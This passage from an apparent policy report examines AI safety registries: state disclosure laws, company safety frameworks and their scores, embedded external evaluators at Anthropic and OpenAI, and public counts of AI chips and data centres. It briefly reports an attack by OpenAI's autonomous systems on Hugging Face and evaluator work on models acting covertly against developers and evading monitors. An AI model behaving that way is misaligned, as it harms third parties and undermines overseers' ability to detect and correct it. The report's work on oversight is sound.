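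None of the state laws requires developers to keep old versions online. A large developer that makes a material change to its framework has 30 days to publish the new text with a justification. Anthropic's changelog promise is almost the same as this duty, and the laws appear to allow the company's withdrawal of its earlier texts. If a state office stored a dated copy of every framework, the public would not have to rely on companies or volunteers to preserve old versions. New York's rules could require developers to submit their frameworks to such an office.

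### New York's registration portal

New York opened a registration portal on 10 November 2026, and large frontier developers have until 1 January 2027 to register, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). The article names the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity, and Trust (DIGIT) as the supervising body. The law assigns the work to an office within the state's Department of Financial Services, and that office may be DIGIT.

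The portal is a register of companies. The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) lists what each must provide: its legal and trading names, addresses, main owners and three contacts. A private company must list owners of 5% or more, including former owners from the past five years. A public company must list only owners of 50% or more, so many will have nobody to list. The statement has no section for models, chips or data centres, although the office can ask for more information.

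Companies must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if they transfer ownership of a model or the information changes materially. A company that fails to register, or doesn't correct false information, can be fined $1,000 a day. That comes to $365,000 a year, less than 0.1% of revenue for even the smallest company covered. Reputation is probably the stronger incentive, because the office must publish a list of registered companies.

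The list will be short but useful. By registering, a company will acknowledge that it has trained, or started to train, a model above 10²⁶ FLOP. The list will also give researchers a fixed set of companies whose websites should contain frameworks and transparency reports, so they can measure how many comply. That calculation will still miss any company that should have registered and didn't. Illinois will publish a similar list, with yearly renewal, so researchers can compare the two. A company may have a good reason to appear on only one, such as having no models in the other state.

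### Who checks the statements

All three states prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and large developers may not mislead the public about whether they follow their frameworks. Statements made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances are exempt. Each state's attorney general can sue a large developer for making a false statement or breaking its own framework. A written promise therefore has some legal weight, although a company can reduce the risk of breaking one by wording it vaguely.

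The maximum penalties differ widely. For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, 3% of turnover is $300 million, while a first violation in any of the three states costs at most $1 million. New York's original act allowed up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The legislature cut both maximums by 90% before the law took effect.

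Penalties matter only if someone finds the violation. EU regulators can demand documents and access to models for testing. California's SB 53 gives no state body an equivalent power to inspect models or internal records. It relies partly on employees, protecting those with safety responsibilities who report a serious danger or a violation. Illinois offers similar protection, but New York's RAISE Act has no section on whistleblowers.

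Carnegie's *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes California's approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while public bodies check their claims. The report defends this as a response to uncertainty, because a government that regulates too early may entrench bad rules, and one that waits for better evidence may act too late. SB 53 is supposed to produce that evidence. But the report concludes that California needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. It also calls for a response to AI that automates AI research, the kind of internal use that public reports cover least.

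Some contributors have since taken jobs that give them a stake in how the law works. Cuéllar, who also co-wrote the 2023 registry proposal, has joined Anthropic. Another writer has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the confidential filings, and a member of the advisory group is now at OpenAI. These moves don't undermine the argument about evidence.

The report is right that disclosures need checking, and its case for trusting companies first is much weaker if nobody ever checks. New York has announced a new research centre at SUNY Binghamton that could provide such checks. According to Chip Dispatch, the centre, with $55 million in donations and capital funding, will independently evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review companies' frameworks. Its staff can test any model on sale, but the RAISE Act gives them no right to examine internal models.

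Illinois has the strongest check of the three states. From 2028, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor gets all reasonably necessary material, including unredacted versions of published documents. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the result. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

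An audit like this could catch the false test date in the Example Labs record, because the auditor could compare the published date with the company's logs. It would be less likely to catch the false computation figure, since a company that claims to be below 10²⁶ FLOP wouldn't hire an auditor.

The auditor measures compliance with the law and the company's own framework, so a company that promises little may find it easier to pass. Security rules can restrict the auditor's note-taking and copying, which could make the findings hard for others to review. The company also chooses and pays the auditor. The ban on tying payment to the audit's results helps, but an auditor that wants next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient.

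In July 2026 the law firm DLA Piper (2026) described Illinois's AI law as the only one in the United States that requires outside audits. It also reported on a discussion draft in Congress, the "Great American AI Act", under which the federal government would license and oversee the organisations that audit large frontier developers. Licensing would let the government remove a careless auditor, though developers would still hire the auditors.

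### One template or a patchwork

Companies complain about the burden of following several laws at once, and lawyers disagree about how much the laws differ. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) calls them an "emerging patchwork", while *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) describes a common model, with the same definitions and thresholds in all three states.

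Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, objected when she signed the original RAISE Act that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". The amended version closely follows California's law and requires the same seven basic items and four summaries. A developer can write one transparency report and use it in all three states.

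The differences between the state laws are in what companies must send to the government. California allows 15 days to report an incident, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours from when the developer has good reason to believe one has occurred. A company could follow the shorter deadline everywhere, but it would still have four offices to notify (two of them in Illinois), two registrations with different renewal dates and, from 2028, an audit. For a company with more than $500 million in revenue, this is probably more a nuisance than a serious cost. Most of these requirements don't apply to smaller frontier developers.

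A shared data format would reduce the work further. If New York's office specified a file for the eleven items in the transparency report, with a code for each developer and model version, a company could fill it in once and post it for all three states. The same file could meet Illinois's requirement for machine-readable summaries. Adding training computation would take two more fields, one for the amount and one for the method used to calculate it.

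## Companies' safety commitments and the outsiders who track them

The state laws make large developers publish safety frameworks, but each company decides what its framework promises. Many of the promises are older than the laws. In July 2023 seven AI companies made voluntary pledges at the White House, including one to have both employees and outsiders test new models before release. A larger group signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each signatory promised to publish a framework stating which risks it would consider intolerable and how it would keep its models from posing them.

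Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) reported in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that twelve companies had kept that promise by late 2025. Six other signatories had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither signed nor published. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) noted in an international review of AI safety that most risk management by AI companies was still voluntary.

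Six companies signed the newest pledge, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the signatories pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. Anthropic's summary of the pledge doesn't specify how much the evaluators may see or publish.

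### One commitment taken apart

Amazon's framework contains a promise about what its staff will do if a model turns out to be dangerous. The team that tests models will report "any evaluation that exceeds the Critical Capability Threshold" to senior leadership. Stelling and colleagues quote the passage, which breaks down as follows:

| Part | What the passage specifies | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
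| Actor | The team that runs the evaluations | Little |
| Trigger | A result above the threshold | Who decides a borderline case |
| Promised action | A report to the senior vice-president for model development, the chief security officer and legal counsel | What the report must contain, and what its readers must do next |
| Deadline | None | Whether the team has a day or three months |
| Exceptions | None | Whether the team may retest the model before reporting |
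| Evidence | The report itself, which stays inside Amazon | How an outsider would learn that it exists |

This is one of the more specific promises in any framework, because it names the recipients and uses "will" where other companies use "may". But an outsider could never find Amazon in breach, because everything the promise covers happens inside the company. Amazon could fix much of this problem by publishing the date of each evaluation and of any report that followed, while keeping the results private.

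Microsoft's framework promises to re-evaluate the company's models at least every six months, to account for improvements that developers can make after the original training. This promise is easier to track. If Microsoft filed the dates of its evaluations, a registry could calculate when the next one was due and mark the promise overdue if nothing new arrived. Anthropic's May 2025 policy promised "approximately annual" outside compliance reviews, so it is unclear whether a review after fifteen months would be late.

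Other promises are impossible to break. Google DeepMind's framework says its mitigations "may be updated if deemed necessary" after a model's release, so the company complies whether it updates them or not. A registry could record the strength of each promise using a codelist with values such as "will", "aims to" and "may". Readers could then exclude the "may" promises when counting how many a company had made.

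### Scoring what the frameworks say

Stelling and colleagues compared the twelve frameworks with 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. They scored each company on each criterion from 0% to 100%, which made 780 judgements, and published the quotation and reasoning behind each one. Firm wording earned more than discretionary wording. The criteria fall into four groups, each worth a quarter of the total. These are the five highest scores, with the median for all twelve companies:

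| Criteria | Anthropic | OpenAI | G42 | Meta | Google DeepMind | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 26% | 32% | 17% | 23% | 22% | 16% |
| Analysing risks | 21% | 28% | 18% | 27% | 21% | 17% |
| Treating risks | 41% | 38% | 24% | 20% | 27% | 21% |
| Governance | 49% | 35% | 38% | 15% | 12% | 20% |
| Overall | 34% | 33% | 24% | 21% | 20% | 18% |

Cohere came last with 8%. If a company adopted the best provision from any of the twelve companies on each criterion, it would score 54%, three times the median. So most companies could promise much more than they do, although nobody has shown that one company could keep all those promises at once.

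The low scores matter more than the order of the companies. One researcher first scored three of the groups of criteria and another scored governance. Two more then reviewed everything, and the team revised the scores until few disagreements remained. Their account of the method doesn't report how often they disagreed at first, so it is hard to know how large a difference between two scores must be to be meaningful. Raising a criterion of average weight from 25% to 50% adds about 0.4 points to the total, and two or three such changes would put Google DeepMind above Meta. Anthropic's lead depends on the governance group, without which OpenAI would score 33% and Anthropic 29%. The study discloses that SaferAI, the organisation behind it, also helped G42 write the framework that came third.

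Other scorers put Google DeepMind well ahead of Meta. AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, because it also counts things such as safety research and model cards. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, uses 33 indicators in its AI Safety Index and also rates Google DeepMind higher. These broader indexes come closer to measuring what companies do, but they need information that companies control. In a survey answer published by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI listed the organisations that had tested its o3 model and said it reports their findings "where possible and relevant". Scorers can credit OpenAI for the tests but can't assess any findings it doesn't publish.

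The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index scores what developers disclose about their models. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) reports that the average score was 40 out of 100. No major developer adequately reported how much its training data overlapped with its test questions. Such overlap can make a model look more capable than it is.

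In *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) call for safety commitments that outsiders can check, compare and track over time. But their 22 indicators measure the readiness of 24 countries, so they can't be used to check whether a company kept its commitments. Fewer than 30% of those countries had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents.

A good score for a framework doesn't show that the company follows it. xAI committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results, but released Grok 4 without a model card. Stelling and colleagues scored the text at face value and acknowledge that this can overrate a company that writes well and underrate one that does more than it publishes. A registry would avoid the problem by keeping the promise in one record and each due date, result or failure in another.

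### Promises that changed

xAI's draft framework included specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities. The final version, released in August 2025, did not. Grok 4, released a month earlier, had already exceeded the draft's thresholds in tests of hacking ability. The company may have had a technical reason to drop them, such as a poor match between the tests and real attacks. But a reader with only the final version wouldn't know that there had been thresholds to exceed. Stelling and colleagues found that commitments had weakened at other companies too, and that without change logs outsiders can't easily tell a sensible revision from a retreat.

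Readers also need old versions of the policies to interpret the scores. Anthropic's 34% applies to its May 2025 policy, which the company replaced in February 2026, so it is not a score for the current policy.

An outside reviewer can preserve a record of an error that the company later corrects. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic summarised a staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no". METR (2026), the nonprofit evaluator, pointed this out and published two reviews, one of the report as first received, which it recommended to readers, and one of the expected revision. If Anthropic corrected the public report without a note, the first review would be the easiest way to learn about the mistake.

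OpenAI's promise on outside evaluators changed within about two months. On 12 September 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to give independent evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems. Anthropic had just made a similar promise, and an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, had alarmed the AI field. On 16 November OpenAI announced a pilot with four organisations. One of them, Transluce, wrote in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access was "not comparable" to an employee's.

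OpenAI said that no standards yet existed for this kind of evaluation and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). That is a fair reason to start small. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, points out that OpenAI presented the pilot as meeting its commitments under the White House accord and didn't mention Altman's September pledge. The pilot may well satisfy the accord, which requires less than the pledge. A registry would list the pledge under its own code and keep it open, perhaps with the status "partly met", until OpenAI fulfilled or withdrew it.

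### Whether precise records would lead companies to promise less

If anyone can look up a broken safety commitment, a company's lawyers have a reason to remove the commitment or make it vaguer. They have a stronger reason where a state can fine a developer for breaking its own safety framework. A registry might then be accurate but contain few meaningful commitments.

But the vague wording predates most of this pressure. Stelling and colleagues examined frameworks from before California's law took effect in January 2026, and most of them already used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for decisions as serious as pausing development. Some companies may have anticipated the law, but there was no public register of commitments to discourage them from being specific, and there was still none when xAI removed its thresholds.

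A small piece of evidence points the other way. According to Vishwarupe and colleagues, Anthropic's April 2026 policy, written after the law took effect, commits the company to publishing risk reports with as few redactions as possible and to giving outside reviewers a fuller private version. One promise from one company proves little, especially since the same policy may have dropped others. A better test would be to count the checkable promises in every version of every framework before and after January 2026, and compare companies the law covers with those it doesn't. With only about a dozen frameworks, that test would probably detect only a large effect.

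Requiring this much detail would probably deter some commitments. Altman might not have made his September pledge if he had needed to file a deadline and a list of exceptions, and that pledge put pressure on OpenAI to let outsiders in. A registry could reduce the loss by letting companies file an "intention", which they could revise without penalty if they gave a dated explanation. It should also avoid ranking companies by the number of commitments they file, since the easiest way to climb would be to file trivial ones. Counting withdrawn promises greatly overstates the loss to outsiders when nobody could have checked those promises.

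### The evidence behind a safety claim

Companies also make claims about models they have already tested, for example that a model is too weak to help build a weapon. Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that researchers can often rerun an ordinary machine-learning experiment but rarely a test used to justify releasing a powerful model. Their paper sets out five types of claim and the evidence each one needs:

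| Type of claim | Example | Evidence needed | What is usually missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | The model refuses 94% of harmful prompts in a standard test | Prompts, judging instructions, model version, scoring rules | Prompts, instructions to raters, reason for the pass mark |
| Improvement through training | Training reduced toxic answers by 80% | Training settings, the model that scored answers during training, test procedure, the original model | The scoring model and the test procedure |
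| Attack by outside testers | Testers found no help with weapons above the threshold | Test protocol, scope, the threshold and the reason for it | Protocol and reason for the threshold |
| Controllability | The model refuses 99% of attempts to trick it | The attempts, the principles used in training, scoring rules, model version | The attempts and the scoring rules |
| Summary of risk | The model poses low risk to critical infrastructure | Scope, method, raters' qualifications, scoring criteria | A clear method and independent access |

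The paper proposes that NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, require authors to list every such claim and choose one of three levels of disclosure for each. Public evidence gives a claim full support. If publishing the evidence would be dangerous, a confidential panel can examine it, and the claim then counts as strong but qualified. If even a panel can't see the evidence, authors may mention the claim as context but may not use it to argue that a model is safe to release. For each claim, authors must also state which version was tested, in what setting, with which safeguards running, and how uncertain the result is.

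A conference can enforce this only for submitted papers, but companies publish their main safety claims in system cards and risk reports. A registry could use the same fields for those documents. Structured fields would also let software catch simple mistakes. In the paper's invented example, a training method "reduces" refusals from 71% to 94%. Software could flag this if the two values and the direction of change were separate fields.

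Conclusions and evidence also need separate fields, because a reviewer can accept one and reject the other. Anthropic's February report concluded that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its Opus 4.6 model, or a weaker one, automating research. METR agreed with that conclusion but judged the report's evidence inadequate. It criticized the staff survey for its small size, coarse answer options and poor framing, and relied instead on evidence that had come out since the model's release, including its own tests.

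METR's later *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also reached a mixed conclusion. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. A registry with a single "reviewer agrees" field would have recorded "yes" both times.

### Evaluators inside the companies

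Until recently, outside evaluators usually tested the final version of a model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a company's own staff may already have used the model for months. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every internal use, and nobody can test those procedures by prompting a finished model. Apollo, which studies whether AI systems deceive their developers, says that testing the final version could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face attack.

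Five arrangements for working inside a company were in place or about to start by early December 2026:

| Evaluator and company | What it examines | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | The company's risk assessments and how far AI speeds up its research | Employee-like access for six staff | Anthropic can require redactions but can't veto a report |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models work covertly against their developers, and whether monitors would notice | Six staff for four months | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
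| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | Saved versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks with a handful of models, at least one of them internal | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |
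| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Researchers work with OpenAI's staff | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* gives the pilot's general terms, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's part. Unlike the others, Goodfire works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it will publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

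None of the twelve companies promised in its 2025 framework to let outside evaluators publish without interference, so all scored 0% on that criterion. Anthropic has since given up its veto over METR's reports, but it has redacted more under the new terms than under the old. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under an agreement that let Anthropic block the whole review, but Anthropic removed nothing. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported that the company had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. This is probably because the October reviewers had seen only a risk report, while the November team had much deeper access to the company's research and so had more confidential material to leave out.

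METR could at least disclose that redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. But readers still have to take serious conclusions on trust. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, and estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that most of the acceleration came from using AI for research.

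Liam Byrne, who chairs a British parliamentary committee, asked Anthropic for the full report. White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December because the missing information could help other developers move faster. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026) replied the same day that a reason to withhold something from the public was not a reason to withhold it from a committee in confidence, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He has the better argument, at least if the committee can keep the copy secure, because Anthropic has already shown the material to one outside organisation.

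At OpenAI, the restrictions start earlier, with what the evaluators can learn. Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to have permission to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI in any substantive conversation with an employee who hasn't been pre-approved. It can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Nightingale's researchers think the restrictions could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding.

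The ban on Transluce publishing results about internal-only models is harder to defend, because the public registers and the states' transparency reports already miss those models. The full findings will still go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so somebody outside management will see them.

Critics also question how independent the evaluators are. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR can't be a real check because Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, but OpenAI provides the computing power and must approve each member of the team.

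Readers can take such ties and restrictions into account if they know about them. Transluce has promised to publish what access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. It will describe its working conditions according to AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. A registry could turn those disclosures into fields and attach them to the safety claim under review. The entry for METR's November report would show deep access, no company veto and heavy redactions, while the entry for Transluce's pilot would list each request that OpenAI declined.

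## Counting AI chips and data centres from public records

Anyone can buy satellite photographs of a company's data centres, whereas an evaluator needs the company's permission to examine its internal models. Large sites also appear in building permits, air-quality permits and company accounts. Epoch AI combines these sources to estimate how much AI computing capacity exists, where it is and who owns it. Its datasets are probably the closest thing to a public register of AI compute, although companies do not submit information to them.

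### What the datasets cover

Epoch AI lists 96 AI data centres with 15.1 gigawatts of power for computing equipment. Most are in the United States. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that the list covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity in December 2026, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. An older list of about 500 clusters relies mainly on company announcements and news reports. The accompanying paper, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), estimated its coverage at 10–20%.

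Two more datasets cover the chips themselves. One estimates how many the five main designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei) have delivered. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the true number is usually within a factor of about 1.5 of the estimate. The other breaks those chips down by owner.

The 46% comes from comparing the capacity at the listed sites with the capacity of all the chips sold, but the two estimates aren't fully independent. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) starts with about 1.3 million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips at two campuses that Anthropic uses, and assumes that these were roughly half of all Trainium2 chips, which gives a total of 2.5 million. Some evidence supports this assumption, including a jump in Amazon's revenue from renting out the chips when the campuses opened. But the data-centre list will appear to cover about half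 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips partly because of this assumption.

The list's coverage of clusters also varies widely between companies. Epoch AI's *Coverage* puts it at 43% for Meta, 10% for Amazon's cloud business and 0% for Apple, as of early 2025. The list included less than 4% of Google's own chips. Using it to compare companies would make Meta look much bigger relative to the others than it was.

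The cluster records have several fields that a registry should copy. Each record has a certainty rating, and Epoch AI's *Estimation* explains that researchers lower it when they have to infer a value. Another field flags a record if there is more than a 20% chance that it duplicates an existing one. Researchers generally save sources as archived web pages, so a company can't remove the evidence by editing its website.

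Epoch AI hides the names of Chinese clusters and rounds their numbers to one significant figure, so systems with 9,600 and 14,000 chips would both appear as 10,000. It did this after reports that Chinese organisations had become less open because American think tanks were writing about them. Outside tracking can therefore reduce the information available to trackers, at least where nobody is legally required to publish it.

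### From cooling fans to gigawatts

AI chips produce so much heat that most large data centres have rows of cooling units outside or on the roof. Epoch AI's researchers count the units in satellite images, measure the fans and compare them with the specifications of hundreds of commercial products. They then calculate:

Power for computing equipment = capacity of each cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

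Total power = power for computing equipment × peak PUE

The cooling overhead accounts for heat from other equipment, such as lighting. Peak power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of the site's total power capacity to the power available for computing equipment. The researchers assume a peak PUE of 1.2 for large cloud companies such as Google and 1.4 for most others.

These ratios could explain why OpenAI's Ohio lease is reported both as 10 gigawatts and as roughly 8 gigawatts of computing capacity. With a peak PUE between 1.2 and 1.4, a site with 8 gigawatts for computing would need 9.6 to 11.2 gigawatts in total.

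Estimates of a data centre's capacity based on its cooling equipment can be very accurate or badly wrong. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, researchers counted seven cooling towers and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly what a permit implied. Epoch AI's first estimate for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin was 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size, because the researchers had mistaken one type of cooling equipment for another. Epoch AI now thinks its estimates of a site's computing power are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80% of the time. The method doesn't work on Amazon's standard buildings because they have no obvious fans outside.

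Researchers use other sources to check the result, but each measures something slightly different:

| Source | What it shows | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Air-quality permit | Number and size of backup generators | Some sites have much less backup power than they use at their peak |
| Satellite image | Cooling equipment installed by a certain date | A mistake about the type of equipment changes the estimate |
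| Company statement | Power, number of chips or opening date | The figure may describe a plan that has changed |
| Chip count | Peak power the servers need | Companies rarely disclose it for a single site |

For the Stargate site that OpenAI uses in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI had six estimates of total power, ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts per building. Some came from direct reports and others from the cooling and chip models. The researchers settled on 147 megawatts. Across eight buildings, the lowest and highest estimates give totals of 1.1 and 1.5 gigawatts. A registry that published only the chosen value would make it look more certain than it is, so the record should also include the range and the source of each estimate.

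The ranking of sites also depends on the unit. The largest site by power in Epoch AI's data is in New Carlisle, Indiana, with 1,037 megawatts for computing equipment. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis is second with 946. But Colossus 2 is first by computing capacity, equivalent to 1.1 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, while New Carlisle is third with the equivalent of 818,000. On these estimates, New Carlisle gets about a third less computing capacity from each megawatt than Colossus 2.

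Epoch AI lists New Carlisle as the first site to reach a gigawatt, but the research firm SemiAnalysis ranks it fourth, according to *Data Centers 2026*. The difference is hard to explain. SemiAnalysis sells its model to companies and doesn't make it public, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. Epoch AI publishes its method, but without much detail on how to read the satellite images.

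Photographs can't show who uses the chips in a data centre. Amazon and Anthropic have both said that Amazon owns the New Carlisle site and Anthropic uses it. At many other sites the rental agreement is secret, so Epoch AI can't be certain who the user is.

### From company accounts to chips

Most chip makers report revenue but not the number of chips they sold, so researchers divide the revenue by an estimated price. For AMD, they must also estimate the revenue from AI chips, because the company reports one figure for its whole data-centre division, which also sells ordinary processors. That figure was $4.34 billion in the third quarter of 2025. The documentation by You et al. puts the AI chips' share at 35–50% in the text and 40–53% in a table. Software could have flagged this small inconsistency if both ranges had come from the same structured record.

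They then had to guess which models AMD had sold. If its AI chips brought in $2 billion, that would be 80,000 chips at $25,000 each or about 133,000 at $15,000. Newer chips cost more but are also faster, so the error in total computing capacity is smaller than the error in the number of chips.

Huawei's sales are harder to estimate. For 2025, SemiAnalysis projected about 805,000 of its main AI chips and the brokerage Bernstein projected 700,000, but the US Commerce Department's figure was 200,000. You et al. think the department may have counted only chips made entirely within China's own supply chain. If so, much of the disagreement is about which chips to count, and a registry field showing where a chip's parts came from would resolve it.

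In January 2026 The Decoder reported Epoch AI's estimate that the world's AI computing capacity had passed the equivalent of 15 million H100s. The figure covers delivered chips, some of which probably still lacked a building or a power connection. A registry's status codelist would therefore need a separate value for "delivered".

### Europe's compulsory reports

The European Union requires data-centre operators to report their own data on energy, water, waste heat and similar matters. According to DLA Piper's *EU Commission proposes new data centre sustainability rating label*, the requirement applies to sites with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing power, and the first reports were due in September 2024.

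*Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability*, a study for the European Commission, found that 770 of an estimated 2,199 data centres had reported, or 35%. The share was 73% in Germany, 15% in Ireland and 7% in Sweden. Six countries supplied no usable figures.

The 35% is only a rough measure of compliance, because nobody knows how many European data centres are above 500 kilowatts. At least 101 of the 770 that reported were below that level. Even the total number of data centres is uncertain. The study gives two totals for Germany, 456 and 529, from different sources. Using the larger total lowers Germany's rate from 73% to 63%.

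The researchers then checked whether the figures were plausible, and about 77% of the reporting data centres passed. One test calculated how many hours a site would have to run at full power to use the energy it reported. Some sites would have needed more than the 8,760 hours in a year.

The averages also look wrong. The average site had 17,075 kilowatts of installed computing power and used 19.8 million kilowatt-hours a year, which would mean it ran at about 13% of capacity. The medians imply about 71%. New sites that were still mostly empty could explain some of the difference, but a few operators may have entered their installed power in the wrong unit. A form that compared the two fields would catch such an error before submission, and the researchers were preparing checks of this kind.

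Some operators couldn't report everything because they didn't have the information. More than half of the reporting sites were colocation data centres, which provide space, power and cooling for other companies' servers. A colocation operator may not know how much work its customers' servers do, or may have promised not to disclose it. An AI registry would need separate filings from the owner of the building, the owner of the chips and the company using them, because any one of them may not have all the facts.

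Even with full compliance, the scheme wouldn't reveal how much AI compute Europe has. It measures server capacity, but according to the study, that measure may not capture the performance of servers with AI chips.

Outsiders can see little of what operators did report. The law requires operators to publish much of this information but exempts trade secrets. The Green Web Foundation's *What we’ve learned about the sustainability of data centres in Europe* reports that operators call the information a trade secret, and that the foundation knew of no penalty for failing to report. The European Commission publishes only aggregated figures. Journalists requested the full data in all 27 member states and asked the Commission for a sample. They met with secrecy, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Data Centre Silence* (2026), so they filed a legal complaint under the Aarhus Convention, a treaty on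 access to environmental information.

In September 2026 the Commission proposed sustainability labels for individual data centres. The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026) reports that the first should appear in 2027. The labels would give people living near a data centre more information about its energy and water use, but wouldn't identify the chips inside or who rents them.

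### Why spending totals mislead

Companies are often more willing to announce their spending than their chip counts. By late October 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion in future spending, according to a Bloomberg count reported in The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026). The total covers data centres, equipment, energy, leases of up to 30 years and some unrelated items.

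Much of the $3 trillion won't pay for new computing capacity. An energy contract buys electricity for machines that another contract may already cover. A $30 billion lease over 30 years adds as much to the total as $30 billion of chips, but the lease pays for about $1 billion of building use a year, while the chips could all arrive next spring. Epoch AI estimates that building and equipping a data centre costs about $38 billion per gigawatt of computing power. If the whole $3 trillion went to new data centres, it would pay for 79 gigawatts, five times the capacity of the 96 sites on Epoch AI's list.

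Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion in future commitments in a securities filing in November, mostly for computing and infrastructure, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (2026). That is about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate of $17 billion per quarter. Readers can't tell from the total how much is due next year and how much in the 2030s, and that timing greatly affects how much computing Anthropic will have and when.

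Adding the $895 billion to the $3 trillion could also count the same machines twice. Anthropic rents computing from Amazon, and Amazon has to buy chips and lease buildings to supply it. Anthropic's commitment to pay Amazon and Amazon's commitments to pay its suppliers can both be real and still cover the same machines. A registry could prevent this mistake by splitting each commitment by type and year and giving the code of the other company involved. It should also record whether either side can cancel.

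### The same chips in two records

Chips are easier to count than dollars, but they can also be counted twice. Suppose a maker sells 100,000 chips to a cloud company, which leases 60,000 of them to an AI developer. The cloud company reports capacity of 100,000 chips and the developer reports 60,000. Both reports are accurate, but adding them gives 160,000 because the leased chips appear in both.

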